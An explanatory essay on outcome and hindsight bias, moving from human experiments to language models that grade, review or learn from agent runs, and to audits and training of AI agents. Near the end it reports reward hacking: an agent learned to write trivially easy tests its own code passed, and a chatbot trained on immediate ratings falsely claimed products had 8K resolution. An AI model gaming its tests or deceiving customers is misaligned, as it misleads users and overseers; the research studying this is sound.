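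People may also judge by results out of habit, as some of Baron and Hershey's participants may have done. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) proposes an explanation of this kind for the results of an experiment. A worker chose between a lottery and a safe payment for an employer, who then divided some money between the worker and a third person. Employers blamed workers for the lottery's result whichever option the worker had chosen, so a worker who took the safe payment could lose money because the lottery would have paid well. Blaming the worker would make sense if the worker were an expert whose job was to predict the lottery's result, but nobody could have predicted it in this experiment.

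### Luck in sport and business

Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe effort perfectly, so researchers look for results that luck alone decided. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) compared football shots that hit the goalpost and went in with shots from similar places on the pitch that hit the post and bounced out. Players in both groups had made nearly the same shot.

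Their data included more than 10,000 such shots from European leagues, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked. The players who scored did not perform significantly better on average than those who didn't, but they got more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The benefit was larger when the goal decided the match and when the player was not yet established in the team. An unlucky newcomer can therefore lose the playing time they need to show their ability.

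Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price applied a similar idea to professional basketball in *Sticking with what (barely) worked*. A team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one point, so its coach has about as much reason to change the lineup. But coaches made more changes after narrow losses. Brownback and Kuhn summarize the study as showing that coaches respond too much to results relative to other information about performance.

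Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied whether chief executives earn more when their companies get lucky. A rise in the price of oil increases an oil company's profits whatever its chief executive does, so pay that rises with the oil price is partly pay for luck. In their 2001 paper, *Are CEOs rewarded for luck? The ones without principals are*, they found that companies did pay for such luck, especially when shareholders supervised the chief executive less closely. "Principals" in the title means owners who keep watch.

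Evaluators may not realize how much of a result is luck. Hong and Henrich found that people underestimate how often guessing succeeds, and they think the same neglect of chance affects evaluations in schools, workplaces and sport. A football coach who believes good players can make the ball go in off the post would see such a goal as a sign of skill. Neglect of chance is a weaker explanation for how employers behaved in Brownback and Kuhn's game, because they knew how many of the six numbers would win and had passed a quiz on the rules.

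### What grading by results teaches

People who expect a reviewer to judge them by results have a reason to choose differently. Suppose an overseer's pay depends on the results of the deletions they approve, and the reviewer subtracts a further penalty k whenever a deletion fails. For an old folder with a 5% risk, approving the deletion is then worth this much to the overseer:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (-10 - k) = 0.45 - 0.05k

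Suppose the agent could instead delete only the duplicate files in the folder, which gains 0.30 and can't break anything. Without a penalty, the overseer should approve deleting the whole folder. Once k exceeds 3, the overseer does better by insisting on the safe option, although this leaves the company 0.15 worse off per folder on average.

The reviewer is unlikely to notice the loss. Over 100 old folders, the safe option gains 30 instead of 45, but failures fall from about five to none, so someone who judges by failures would conclude that the penalty had worked.

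Adding credit for successes can have the opposite effect and encourage reckless decisions. Deleting a recently opened folder has a 20% risk of failure and an expected value of -1.2. If the reviewer adds k after each success and subtracts k after each failure, approving the deletion is worth -1.2 + 0.6k to the overseer, which is positive once k exceeds 2.

### Rewarding the worse choice

Moritz Loewenfeld tested whether employers really create such incentives. In the experiment that Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, describes, a worker chose between two lotteries for an employer. This example shows how they worked. Each of the three states is equally likely, and the worse lottery's payoffs come in two different orders:

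| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Worse lottery, first order | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Worse lottery, second order | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The better lottery pays 11, 6 or 1, and the worse one pays 10, 5 or 0. Anyone who prefers more money should want the better lottery, however they feel about risk. With the first order, though, the worse lottery pays more in two of the three states. An employer who compares only what the two lotteries actually paid will usually think the worker should have chosen the worse one.

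In Loewenfeld's model, an employer mixes this comparison with a fair one. The weight on results is λ (lambda), which runs from 0 for an unbiased employer to 1 for one who considers nothing else. If the employer values each lottery by its average payoff, the worker gets a bonus when

λ × (chosen payoff - other payoff) + (1 - λ) × (chosen average - other average) > 0

If the worker chooses the better lottery under the first order and state 2 occurs, the chosen lottery pays 4 less than the other but is worth 1 more on average, so the left side is -4λ + (1 - λ), or 1 - 5λ. The same is true in state 3. An employer with λ above 0.2 therefore withholds the bonus in two states out of three, and would have paid it in those states if the worker had chosen the worse lottery. Under the second order, even an employer who judges only by results rewards the better lottery in two states out of three.

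In the experiment, employers saw which lottery the worker had chosen and how much each lottery had paid. They then gave a €10 bonus either to that worker or to another worker picked at random, so withholding it saved them nothing. Later they chose between the lotteries for themselves.

When the worse lottery usually paid more, many employers rewarded workers for choosing it. Among employers whose bonuses favored one lottery over the other, 71% favored the worse one even though they picked the better one for themselves. This did not happen when the better lottery usually paid more, or in a separate group that had to set the bonus before learning the result.

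Loewenfeld estimates that employers gave results a weight of 59% on average. But about two thirds of employers relied entirely on results, and most of the others ignored them. Employers who answered quickly, and those who did badly on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, tended to be more biased.

Most workers expected a better chance of a bonus from the worse lottery when it usually paid more, and if anything they slightly overestimated the bias. Yet most of those who expected this still chose the better lottery. Workers who did well on the puzzles or studied economics were more likely to act on what they expected and choose the worse one. Biased rewards may therefore do the most damage when the people receiving them think strategically.

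A limit of this design is that an employer's bonus could not influence what the same worker did next. In *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, Loewenfeld (2025) followed up with a version in which workers made repeated choices for one employer and learned after each choice whether they had earned the bonus. The follow-up also showed employers a summary of the incentives they had created and let them revise their decisions. Employers still rewarded the worse choice in the repeated version, and the summary did not eliminate this.

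The model fits the case of recently opened folders well. Deleting one turns out better than leaving it alone 80% of the time, but is worse on average. After a success, the rule gives λ × 1 + (1 - λ) × (-1.2), or 2.2λ - 1.2, which is positive when λ is above about 0.55. An employer with Loewenfeld's average weight of 59% would therefore reward deleting the folder 80% of the time and leaving it alone 20%. The estimate comes from lotteries, so the weight could be quite different for people reviewing software.

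### Suspicion that finds nothing

Judging by results can also discourage people from checking for problems. Auditors are supposed to follow up anything suspicious in a company's books, but most suspicious entries have an innocent explanation. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower ratings to auditors who had good reason to investigate but found no misstatement. Their investigations had taken time and money that looked wasted in hindsight.

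Suppose an auditor can follow up a strange entry at a cost of 1, with a 20% chance of uncovering an error that is worth 10 to find. Following it up has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 - 1 = 1, although four out of five investigations find nothing. If evaluators subtract k for each investigation that finds nothing, the expected value to the auditor falls to 1 - 0.8k. Once k exceeds 1.25, an auditor who cares only about the evaluation will leave the entry alone.

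The effect may be hard to see from outside, because an auditor who stops looking for errors avoids the bad evaluations, and the errors they would have found may not be discovered for years, if ever.

### When effort is hidden

When employers can't see effort, the informativeness principle justifies paying for results, so a reward that depends partly on luck is not proof of bias.

A policy that gives people a lasting advantage for early luck can still be sensible. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) analyzed an organization that wants to select the more able of two people but sees only a rough measure of performance, which mixes ability, effort and luck. They proved that the best selection process favors whoever performs well early, even when luck matters far more than differences in ability. A company that promotes early winners may therefore be choosing as well as it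 can, even though many of them were just lucky.

This objection doesn't apply to the employers in Brownback and Kuhn's study, who knew exactly how much effort the worker had made and could have punished low effort directly. It also doesn't apply to the employers studied by Loewenfeld or by Gurdal and colleagues, who knew what the worker had chosen and that the worker couldn't foresee the result.

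The objection mostly doesn't apply to the football study either. Coaches can't observe everything about a player, but they learn almost nothing more from whether a shot off the post goes in. The objection applies slightly more to narrow basketball games, since a one-point win is some evidence, though weak, that a team played better. It also applies to the result for financial auditors unless the evaluators knew everything that had made the auditor suspicious. If they didn't, finding nothing would be some evidence that the suspicion was weak.

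Executive pay is the hardest case to interpret. A high oil price may lead rival oil companies to offer more for experienced managers, and a company might raise pay to keep its own, even though the price isn't evidence of a chief executive's effort. The link with weak supervision suggests another explanation, that chief executives use good years to get raises from boards that don't resist, which could happen without anyone mistaking luck for skill.

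People don't always give results too much weight when the choices behind them are hidden. In *By chance or by choice?*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021) had leaders choose between two investments for a group. One cost the leader more but succeeded 75% of the time, while the other succeeded 25% of the time. Group members had to judge from the result which one the leader had picked. A member who initially thought both choices equally likely should have put the chance of the costlier one at 75% after a success and 25% after a failure.

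Group members gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Allowing for that, they responded to failures about as much as they should have under Bayes' theorem, but they put successes down to luck and gave leaders too little credit for them. This was the opposite of what happened to the football players. The people who gave the least credit were mostly those who would have chosen the cheap investment themselves, so they may have assumed that the leader was as selfish as they were.

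## Language models that judge or learn with the result in view

Language models now do some of the judging that people did in these experiments. A model graded the flagged sessions in Anthropic's audit of its coding agent, and many agents review their own past runs to learn from them. Models learn from human-written text, so they may have picked up outcome bias and hindsight bias, but they might be better than people at sticking to stated odds.

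### Lessons from a chance failure

After a run, some agents have a model write down what to do differently, and they read this lesson before later runs. If a sound decision fails by chance, the lesson may be to stop making it. If an agent deletes only old folders and each deletion has a 5% chance of failure, it will more likely than not have had a failure by its 14th deletion, so it could learn a wrong lesson early.

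*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in a study with a publicly registered plan. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. An agent could do each task with either of two tools that cost the same. According to a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

Nakayashiki scripted an agent's previous run, varying whether the agent chose the better or the worse tool and whether the result was a success or a temporary error. A model read the script and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and one item from memory, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The item was the lesson, the lesson written after the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers.

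One more failure should hardly matter to this choice. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Adding a failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%. In every task, no single result would have changed which tool was better.

After the better tool had failed by chance, sessions with the lesson from that failure in memory chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% both for sessions with an irrelevant fact in memory and for sessions with a lesson written after a success. All these sessions had the same log and the same information about the failure, so the memory item made the difference. But when the previous run had succeeded, sessions with the failure lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. No memory item only repeated that the tool had failed,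 so we can't tell whether the advice mattered or a second mention of the failure would have been enough.

The average loss is small if the agent reads the lesson only once. In the sample task, the better tool fails about 16% of the time, the lesson adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of switching, and switching lowers the chance of success by 24 points. Multiplying these gives a loss of about 0.4 percentage points per run. A lesson that stays in memory for months could cause a larger loss, but Nakayashiki did not test lessons that accumulate.

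Switching was more unreasonable in some tasks than in others. In half of them, the log stated that failures were independent one-off events, so choosing the worse tool was clearly a mistake, and the effect of the lesson was 4.2 points. In the other half, the log did not say this, and the effect was 18.1 points. There, a model could have taken the recent failure as a sign that the tool was still broken. If a broken tool always fails, switching in the sample task makes sense only when the chance that the tool is still broken is above 28%. That would be a high estimate for a tool described as "operational today", and models that read an irrelevant fact almost never switched, although they had the same reason for suspicion. Still, Nakayashiki told the models only that their memory came from earlier runs, so they may have thought the lesson reflected experience that the log left out.

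Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, the model chose it again in 0.4% of next runs with the lesson and in 0.3% with an irrelevant fact. The instructions for writing lessons may explain the difference. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses different instructions after successes and failures. The failure instruction includes "reflect and think why the trajectory failed", which implies that something other than luck went wrong. The scripts also differed, because the agent gave a reason only for choosing the better tool. The experiment can't show whether either difference mattered.

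### Models and instructions

The models differ widely around this average. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, depending on what the model had in memory. The last two columns are for lessons written under reworded instructions.

| Model | Irrelevant fact | Original lesson | Lesson with a note on decision quality | Lesson from a single instruction |
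|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
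| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Some of the lessons contained sound reasoning about luck. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and recommended keeping the more reliable tool. Grok 4.7 wrote the opposite in a task where, according to the log, failures were independent: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check."

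In other cases, the next session misapplied the lesson. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if the first tool fails, an agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. The session that read this switched tools at the start of the next run instead. It misread a recovery plan, and it could make this mistake without thinking the original choice was bad. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't show whether errors came from how a model wrote the lessons or how it read them.

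The note on decision quality added three sentences to the original instruction. These included instructions for the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was unsound, along with a reminder that one result is not evidence by itself. The other rewording used the same instruction after successes and failures and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. This second rewording had the larger effect on average, but it changed two things at once. Neither rewording clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

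Every failure in the study was due to chance, so an instruction that made models ignore all failures would also have looked successful. Nakayashiki did not test whether models given the new instructions would still learn from a tool that had actually broken.

A model that resists a bad instruction may still be misled by lessons it drew itself. In another condition, the memory item told the model to use the worse tool, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never chose that tool, and Grok 4.7 chose it in 4 of 1,024 answers. But both chose it more than 10% of the time after reading their own lessons from chance failures.

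### Hindsight in language models

Early chatbots showed strong hindsight effects when they judged people. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on legal responsibility with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. In one experiment, each model estimated the chance of harm before learning how a story ended. It then saw its estimate and either a neutral or a bad ending, and estimated the chance of harm again. It also judged how reckless, negligent and blameworthy the person was, and how much punishment they deserved.

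The ending changed all of these judgments for every model except Gemini Pro, which gave only 28 valid answers out of 100. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, while the largest among people was 0.83. The models' effects were larger partly because their answers varied only about half as much as people's, which raises d. With that smaller spread, the largest gap among people would have given a d of about 1.5, so the difference in spread could explain the models' smallest effects but not their largest.

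Seeing both endings side by side helped some models. GPT-4 put the chance of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 of its valid answers and no longer judged negligence differently. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. For Claude 2.1, the effect on negligence shrank, but the effects on blame and punishment grew. For Llama 2, nearly all the effects grew. These models are about three years old, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

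Newer studies of hindsight in models come mostly from medicine. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 paper by Matsuura and colleagues, *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, which found that language models' judgments shifted when the models saw a patient's complete timeline, including later events.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI systems that make a series of medical decisions. Some systems received a patient's complete record at the start, but a judge scored each decision by what was knowable at that point in the case. About 28% of the faults the judge recorded for these systems were claims that the evidence available at the time did not support, compared with about 15% for systems that received the evidence step by step. The researchers gave each piece of evidence a random four-character code, so a system that cited the code of a later test result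 had plainly used hindsight. But unsupported claims can also be inventions, so the difference between the two shares is only a rough measure of hindsight.

A model may know the result of a decision even if the file it reviews omits it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, told models to reason as if it were an earlier date and found that they often used knowledge of later events from their training. A model reviewing last month's outage probably has no such knowledge, but one reviewing a famous accident might.

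The record a model works from can also contain hindsight. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) studied tests in which models diagnose patients from written case summaries, which usually come from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. Four models picked the correct diagnosis from 50 categories 25.4% of the time when given information recorded when the patient arrived, 39.7% when given summaries of the kind used in such tests, and 45.3% when given the histories in discharge notes.

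Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gap almost unchanged, because other words can point to the answer. "Melena", for example, means dark stools and suggests bleeding in the gut. But a patient might have reported that symptom on arrival, and the hospital records did not preserve what patients said then, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as the most that hindsight could explain. Similarly, an engineer's report on an outage could suggest what went wrong by spending two pages on one forgotten setting, even with the result crossed out.

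### Approvals that follow earlier decisions

A model acting as an overseer may also see how similar requests were decided in the past. Yao, Chen and colleagues (*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, 2026) tested how this affects decisions on refund, warranty and claim requests under written rules. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed it each one alongside three near-copies and their recorded decisions.

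One guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts. When shown three weaker requests marked as denied, it approved the guest's request in none of six attempts. When the same three cases were marked as approved, it approved the request in all six. Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points.

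Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written rules take precedence reduced the effect from 39 to 22 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29 points.

The cases in this study record earlier decisions to approve or deny, but not whether any approval later turned out well, so the study doesn't test outcome bias. But it suggests how a biased grade could spread. In a version where a keyword search picked the past cases, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 25 points toward the reversed decisions. If a reviewer marks the deletion of an old folder as a mistake because a service broke, and the company stores that verdict, an overseer model that later finds the case may reject a sound deletion.

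Removing the verdicts doesn't make past cases neutral either. All six Claude and GPT models that Yao and colleagues tested approved less often, by 13 to 41 points, when shown strong past cases with no recorded decision than when shown weak ones. For example, a guest who had ten minutes of hot water seems to have little to complain about compared with one who had none. The models may have been using a contrast that the rules make relevant, or applying a stricter standard without reason.

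A model that resists one of these influences may not resist the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never chose the worse tool after a chance failure in Nakayashiki's study, but past decisions raised its approvals by 11 points. GPT-6 Luna chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time, but past decisions shifted its approvals by 23 points. Yao and colleagues found no pull toward past decisions in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which also ignored chance failures. On one set of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from past decisions.

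### Faulty reasoning with a right answer

Researchers have more often studied a related fault, in which a model judging a solution overlooks bad reasoning because the final answer is right. For example, the reasoning might be that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The answer is correct, but the same reasoning would wrongly make 3.1 greater than 3.22.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested for this fault, which they call fallacy oversight. They used 500 questions from an existing benchmark, each with two responses that reached the correct answer, one clearer than the other. A language model had rewritten the clearer response so that its reasoning was broken. A judge that reads the reasoning should prefer the unaltered response.

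The judges included eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of them detected the broken reasoning. For the typical model, the probability of preferring the rewritten response fell by 0.83 on average. But the fault was easier to detect because the judges compared the broken response with a sound one. Lukassen and colleagues did not test judges that score a single answer, as a reviewer with one agent's log has to do.

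Overlooking a fault because the answer is right resembles outcome bias, since in both cases the judge relies on the result instead of examining the process. But a result can prove more in arithmetic, where correct steps from correct premises can't lead to a wrong answer, so a wrong answer proves that there is an error somewhere. A right answer is weaker evidence about the reasoning, but still useful. Suppose 90% of solutions have sound reasoning and 30% of the faulty ones reach the right answer anyway. Then about 97% of the solutions with right answers have sound reasoning, and a judge with little time can reasonably rely on the answer.

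A failed deletion is much weaker evidence of a mistake than a wrong answer is, because sound deletions sometimes fail too. A judge may be right to lower a solution's score for a wrong answer even without finding the error, but is wrong to lower the score of an unlucky deletion when the log is complete.

Another difference is that the test for fallacy oversight keeps the answer correct and changes the reasoning, while a test for outcome bias has to keep the reasoning the same and change the result. A judge could pass the first test by spotting every broken step and still lower the grade of a sound decision that ended badly.

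In medicine, a good doctor can miss a diagnosis and a careless one can get it right. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, AI systems with complete records reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 77.8% of cases but made at least one unacceptable decision in 88.7%. At least 66.5% of cases therefore had both an acceptable diagnosis and an unacceptable decision. A judge who looked only at the diagnosis would have passed all of those, which is why some graders score the process and the result separately.

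### Grading an AI agent's luck

The most direct test would change only the luck in an AI agent's record and ask a language model to grade the decision. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Nakayashiki changed only the luck, but measured the next choice of tool. Almeida and colleagues collected judgments of negligence and blame, but these were about a person's conduct. Yao and colleagues measured approvals, but changed earlier verdicts rather than results. The simulated participants in *Twin-2K-500* graded a physician's decision, and the odds differed between the two versions.

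A model that ignored chance failures in Nakayashiki's study might still grade unfairly. When choosing between two tools, a model could rate one much lower after a single failure and still prefer it to a clearly worse one. Lukassen and colleagues found shifts of this kind when they added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one response. With several of these cues, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts, even though its verdict stayed the same.

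Nakayashiki's scripts could be used for the missing test, because they include both a success and a failure for each choice of tool. A model could grade the agent's choice on a fine scale in each version. Using only the tasks with a note in the logs that failures are independent would rule out the suspicion that the tool was still broken, so any gap between the two grades would be outcome bias.

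## How luck distorts audits of AI agents and their overseers

In an audit, someone picks which actions to review, a person or model grades them, and the company then uses the grades. Luck can distort every step, and a poor choice of cases can mislead the company even if every grade is correct.

In the earlier example of 1,000 deletions, 800 are sound with a 5% risk of failure, and 200 are unsound with a 20% risk. On average 80 fail, 40 from each group. The other 160 unsound deletions succeed, so there is no outage to investigate.

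### Picking the cases

Suppose the company can afford to review 80 deletions. It could review the 80 that failed, or draw 80 at random from the log.

| | The 80 failures | 80 drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound deletions among them | 40 | about 16 |
| Share that are unsound | 50% | about 20% |
| Deletions that ended well | 0 | about 74 |

Reviewing the failures turns up 2.5 times as many individual mistakes as reviewing the random sample, but it overstates how often the agent decides badly. A manager who took the failures as typical would think half of the agent's deletions were unsound, when the real share is one in five. The random sample gives roughly the right share, although with only 80 cases the number of unsound deletions could easily be anywhere from 9 to 23.

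A company that knew the failure rates could correct for the way it picked the cases by counting each failed sound deletion as 20 sound ones and each failed unsound deletion as five unsound ones. That would give back the original 800 and 200. But the company is often trying to find out the failure rates.

No correction can account for a mistake that has not yet caused a failure. Suppose the agent also deletes 200 folders without checking that a copy exists. Each deletion has a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, so its expected value is about -4. That is more than three times as bad as deleting a recently opened folder. Yet there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 deletions fails, and then a company that reviews only failures will not discover its agent's worst recurring mistake.

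### Grading them

Suppose that reviewers condemn 10% of sound deletions when they don't know the result, and 40% when they know the deletion failed. That increase of 30 percentage points is about as large as the one Caplan and colleagues found among anesthesiologists reviewing cases when the patient's injury was described as permanent instead of temporary. Reviewers who knew the results would then condemn 16 of the 40 sound deletions that failed, instead of 4. The 12 extra condemnations are all due to bias if the log is complete. If it is incomplete, a failure can be fair evidence against the decision, so some of the increase might be reasonable.

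Suppose also that reviewers recognize 80% of unsound deletions whether or not they know the result. They would then correctly condemn 32 unsound deletions among the 80 failures. In total, they would condemn 48 deletions if they knew the results, a third of them wrongly, and 36 if they didn't, one in nine of them wrongly.

Random sampling does not fix this. In the random sample, reviewers who didn't know the results would condemn about 13 unsound deletions and 6 sound ones, so about a third of the condemnations would again be wrong. The reason is different, though. Sound deletions outnumber unsound ones four to one in this sample, so wrongly condemning even 10% of them produces several errors. Reviewers who knew the results might also be too lenient, since about 13 of the 16 unsound deletions in the sample would have ended well.

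Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a panel whose members each make random errors and also have lasting biases, which they partly share. If k reviewers average their grades and the correlation between their biases is ρ, the variance of the panel's bias is

σ² × [ρ + (1 - ρ) / k]

where σ² is the variance of one reviewer's bias. A larger panel shrinks the second term but not the first. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve reviewers remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent reviewers would, although their random error falls to 29% of a single reviewer's. A bias that everyone has to the same degree does not shrink at all. If all twelve reviewers know about the outage and all tend to mark down failures, they will agree with each other more closely than before and still be too harsh. The same could happen with a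 panel of language models, because, as Arbuzov notes, different models tend to make correlated errors.

### Acting on the grades

A company whose reviewers condemned 48 of 80 failed deletions might forbid its agent to delete anything. The ban would leave the company 120 worse off, because the 1,000 deletions gained 920 and lost 800, but it would look like a success because failures would fall from 80 to none. Blocking only the 200 unsound deletions would have raised the total from 120 to 360.

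Companies can also use grades to choose training examples. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who build training sets from agent runs commonly keep the runs that passed and treat them all as equally good. For the storage agent, keeping only successful deletions would reduce the share of unsound examples only slightly, from 20% to 17%.

### Auditing an overseer's forecasts

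An overseer who approves a deletion implicitly forecasts a chance of failure below the break-even 9.1%. Suppose the overseer writes down a forecast of 5%. One failure does not refute it, since even when a 5% forecast is correct, a failure will follow one time in 20.

A hundred such forecasts are a much better test. If the 5% estimate is right, about five of the deletions should fail, and ten or more would fail by chance only about 3% of the time. If the real chance of failure were 20%, ten or more failures would be almost certain. The test is weaker when the overseer is only slightly too optimistic. At a real failure rate of 10%, the approvals would be unsound, but fewer than ten deletions would still fail about 45% of the time.

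Smaller samples provide even weaker evidence. If an overseer approves 20 actions and correctly forecasts a 5% chance of failure for each, the probability of four or more failures is only 1.6%. But even if the overseer's approvals really failed 20% of the time, only 59% of such samples would contain four or more failures.

These figures again assume that folders fail independently, but folders belonging to the same service may not. Testing many people also produces false alarms. If 30 overseers in a company each make 100 forecasts of a 5% chance of failure, and all the forecasts are correct, there is a 58% chance that at least one overseer will have ten or more failures. A manager who looks only at the worst record will then suspect someone who did nothing wrong.

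A low overall failure rate can also hide bad approvals. An overseer who approved all 1,000 deletions without reading them would have a failure rate of 8%, which is below the break-even rate, and the company would still gain 120 overall. The problem appears only when the auditor sorts the approvals by what the overseer could have seen, such as how recently someone had opened the folder.

Rejections are harder to audit because they usually have no visible result. If an overseer wrongly rejects 300 deletions of old folders, the company loses 135 on average, but nothing breaks and no engineer writes a report.

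### What the overseer should have seen

After an outage, reviewers search the request the overseer approved for warning signs, and they often find one. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 requests to delete old folders contain a note that another team once used the folder. Ten of those 150 deletions fail, as do 40 of the other 850. The chance of failure is 6.7% with the note and 4.7% without it. Both are below the 9.1% threshold, so the overseer is right to approve the deletion in either case.

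A reviewer who investigates the 50 failures will find the note in ten of them and may conclude that the overseer missed ten warnings. The reviewer never sees the 140 requests with the same note that caused no trouble. Hindsight makes the mistake worse, because once engineers have traced the outage to the other team's service, the note looks like the most important line in the request. Knowing the ending similarly changed which facts seemed relevant to Fischhoff's students. A reviewer who has spent a day on a request that the overseer had a minute to read may also overestimate what the overseer could reasonably have found out.

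Overseers who expect to be judged this way may approve too little. Under the rates assumed above, an overseer who approves deleting an old folder has a 2% chance of being wrongly condemned (a 5% chance that the deletion fails times a 40% chance of condemnation if it does). An overseer who rejects the deletion has almost no such risk, because leaving a folder alone can't cause an outage. The overseer may therefore do better by refusing a deletion that would benefit the company, as with the penalties for failure described earlier.

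This inference from incentives fits the finding that evaluators mark down auditors for investigations that find nothing, but it may not hold for every overseer. The users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of single actions, and most of the testers missed a dangerous command. People who click through prompts on their own computers probably don't worry much about a later audit. Excessive caution seems more likely among employees who have to answer for each approval.

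Results can also affect how much overseers trust the AI systems that advise them. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people 150 pictures. In each of 40 rounds of a memory test, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

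In an experiment using a memory task, an aid's wrong recommendation reduced participants' trust more when their final answer was also wrong. The aid had made the same kind of mistake either way, so the extra loss of trust resembles outcome bias. Wrong recommendations also reduced trust by more than correct ones increased it, but that may be reasonable, because when an aid is usually right, an error is more informative about its reliability than another correct answer. Overseers approving an agent's actions might react differently from participants in a memory task.

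### Rewards before or after the result

When developers use grades to train an agent, luck averages out over thousands of attempts. For example, the average reward across 10,000 deletions of old folders will usually be within 0.05 of the expected value, 0.45.

Averaging does not remove a grader's extra penalty for failure. If the grader subtracts an extra 12 whenever a deletion fails, the average reward over many attempts approaches 0.45 - 0.05 × 12, or -0.15. The agent will learn to leave old folders alone, and any extra penalty above 9 would have the same effect. A bias that would distort one judgment in a single review can therefore change what the agent does every time if the grader is used in training.

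Approval in advance avoids this penalty because the overseer doesn't know the result. MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, trains agents this way, though its purpose is to stop them from manipulating results. In one of their experiments, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests its own code could pass. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Under MONA, the agent could not earn more for its tests by making them easier to pass. It earned lower rewards during training but wrote better programs.

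In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite order, in which people give feedback only after seeing the consequences. They studied chatbots that advise customers. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings people give at the end of a conversation. At that point, a customer's rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In one example, a chatbot trained on such ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

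In their method, a language model predicts what the customer will buy and whether it will meet their needs, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. The predicted outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Liang and colleagues tested chatbots trained in both ways with 200 people, who had to shop for items with particular features. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and -1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price the person paid.

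| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

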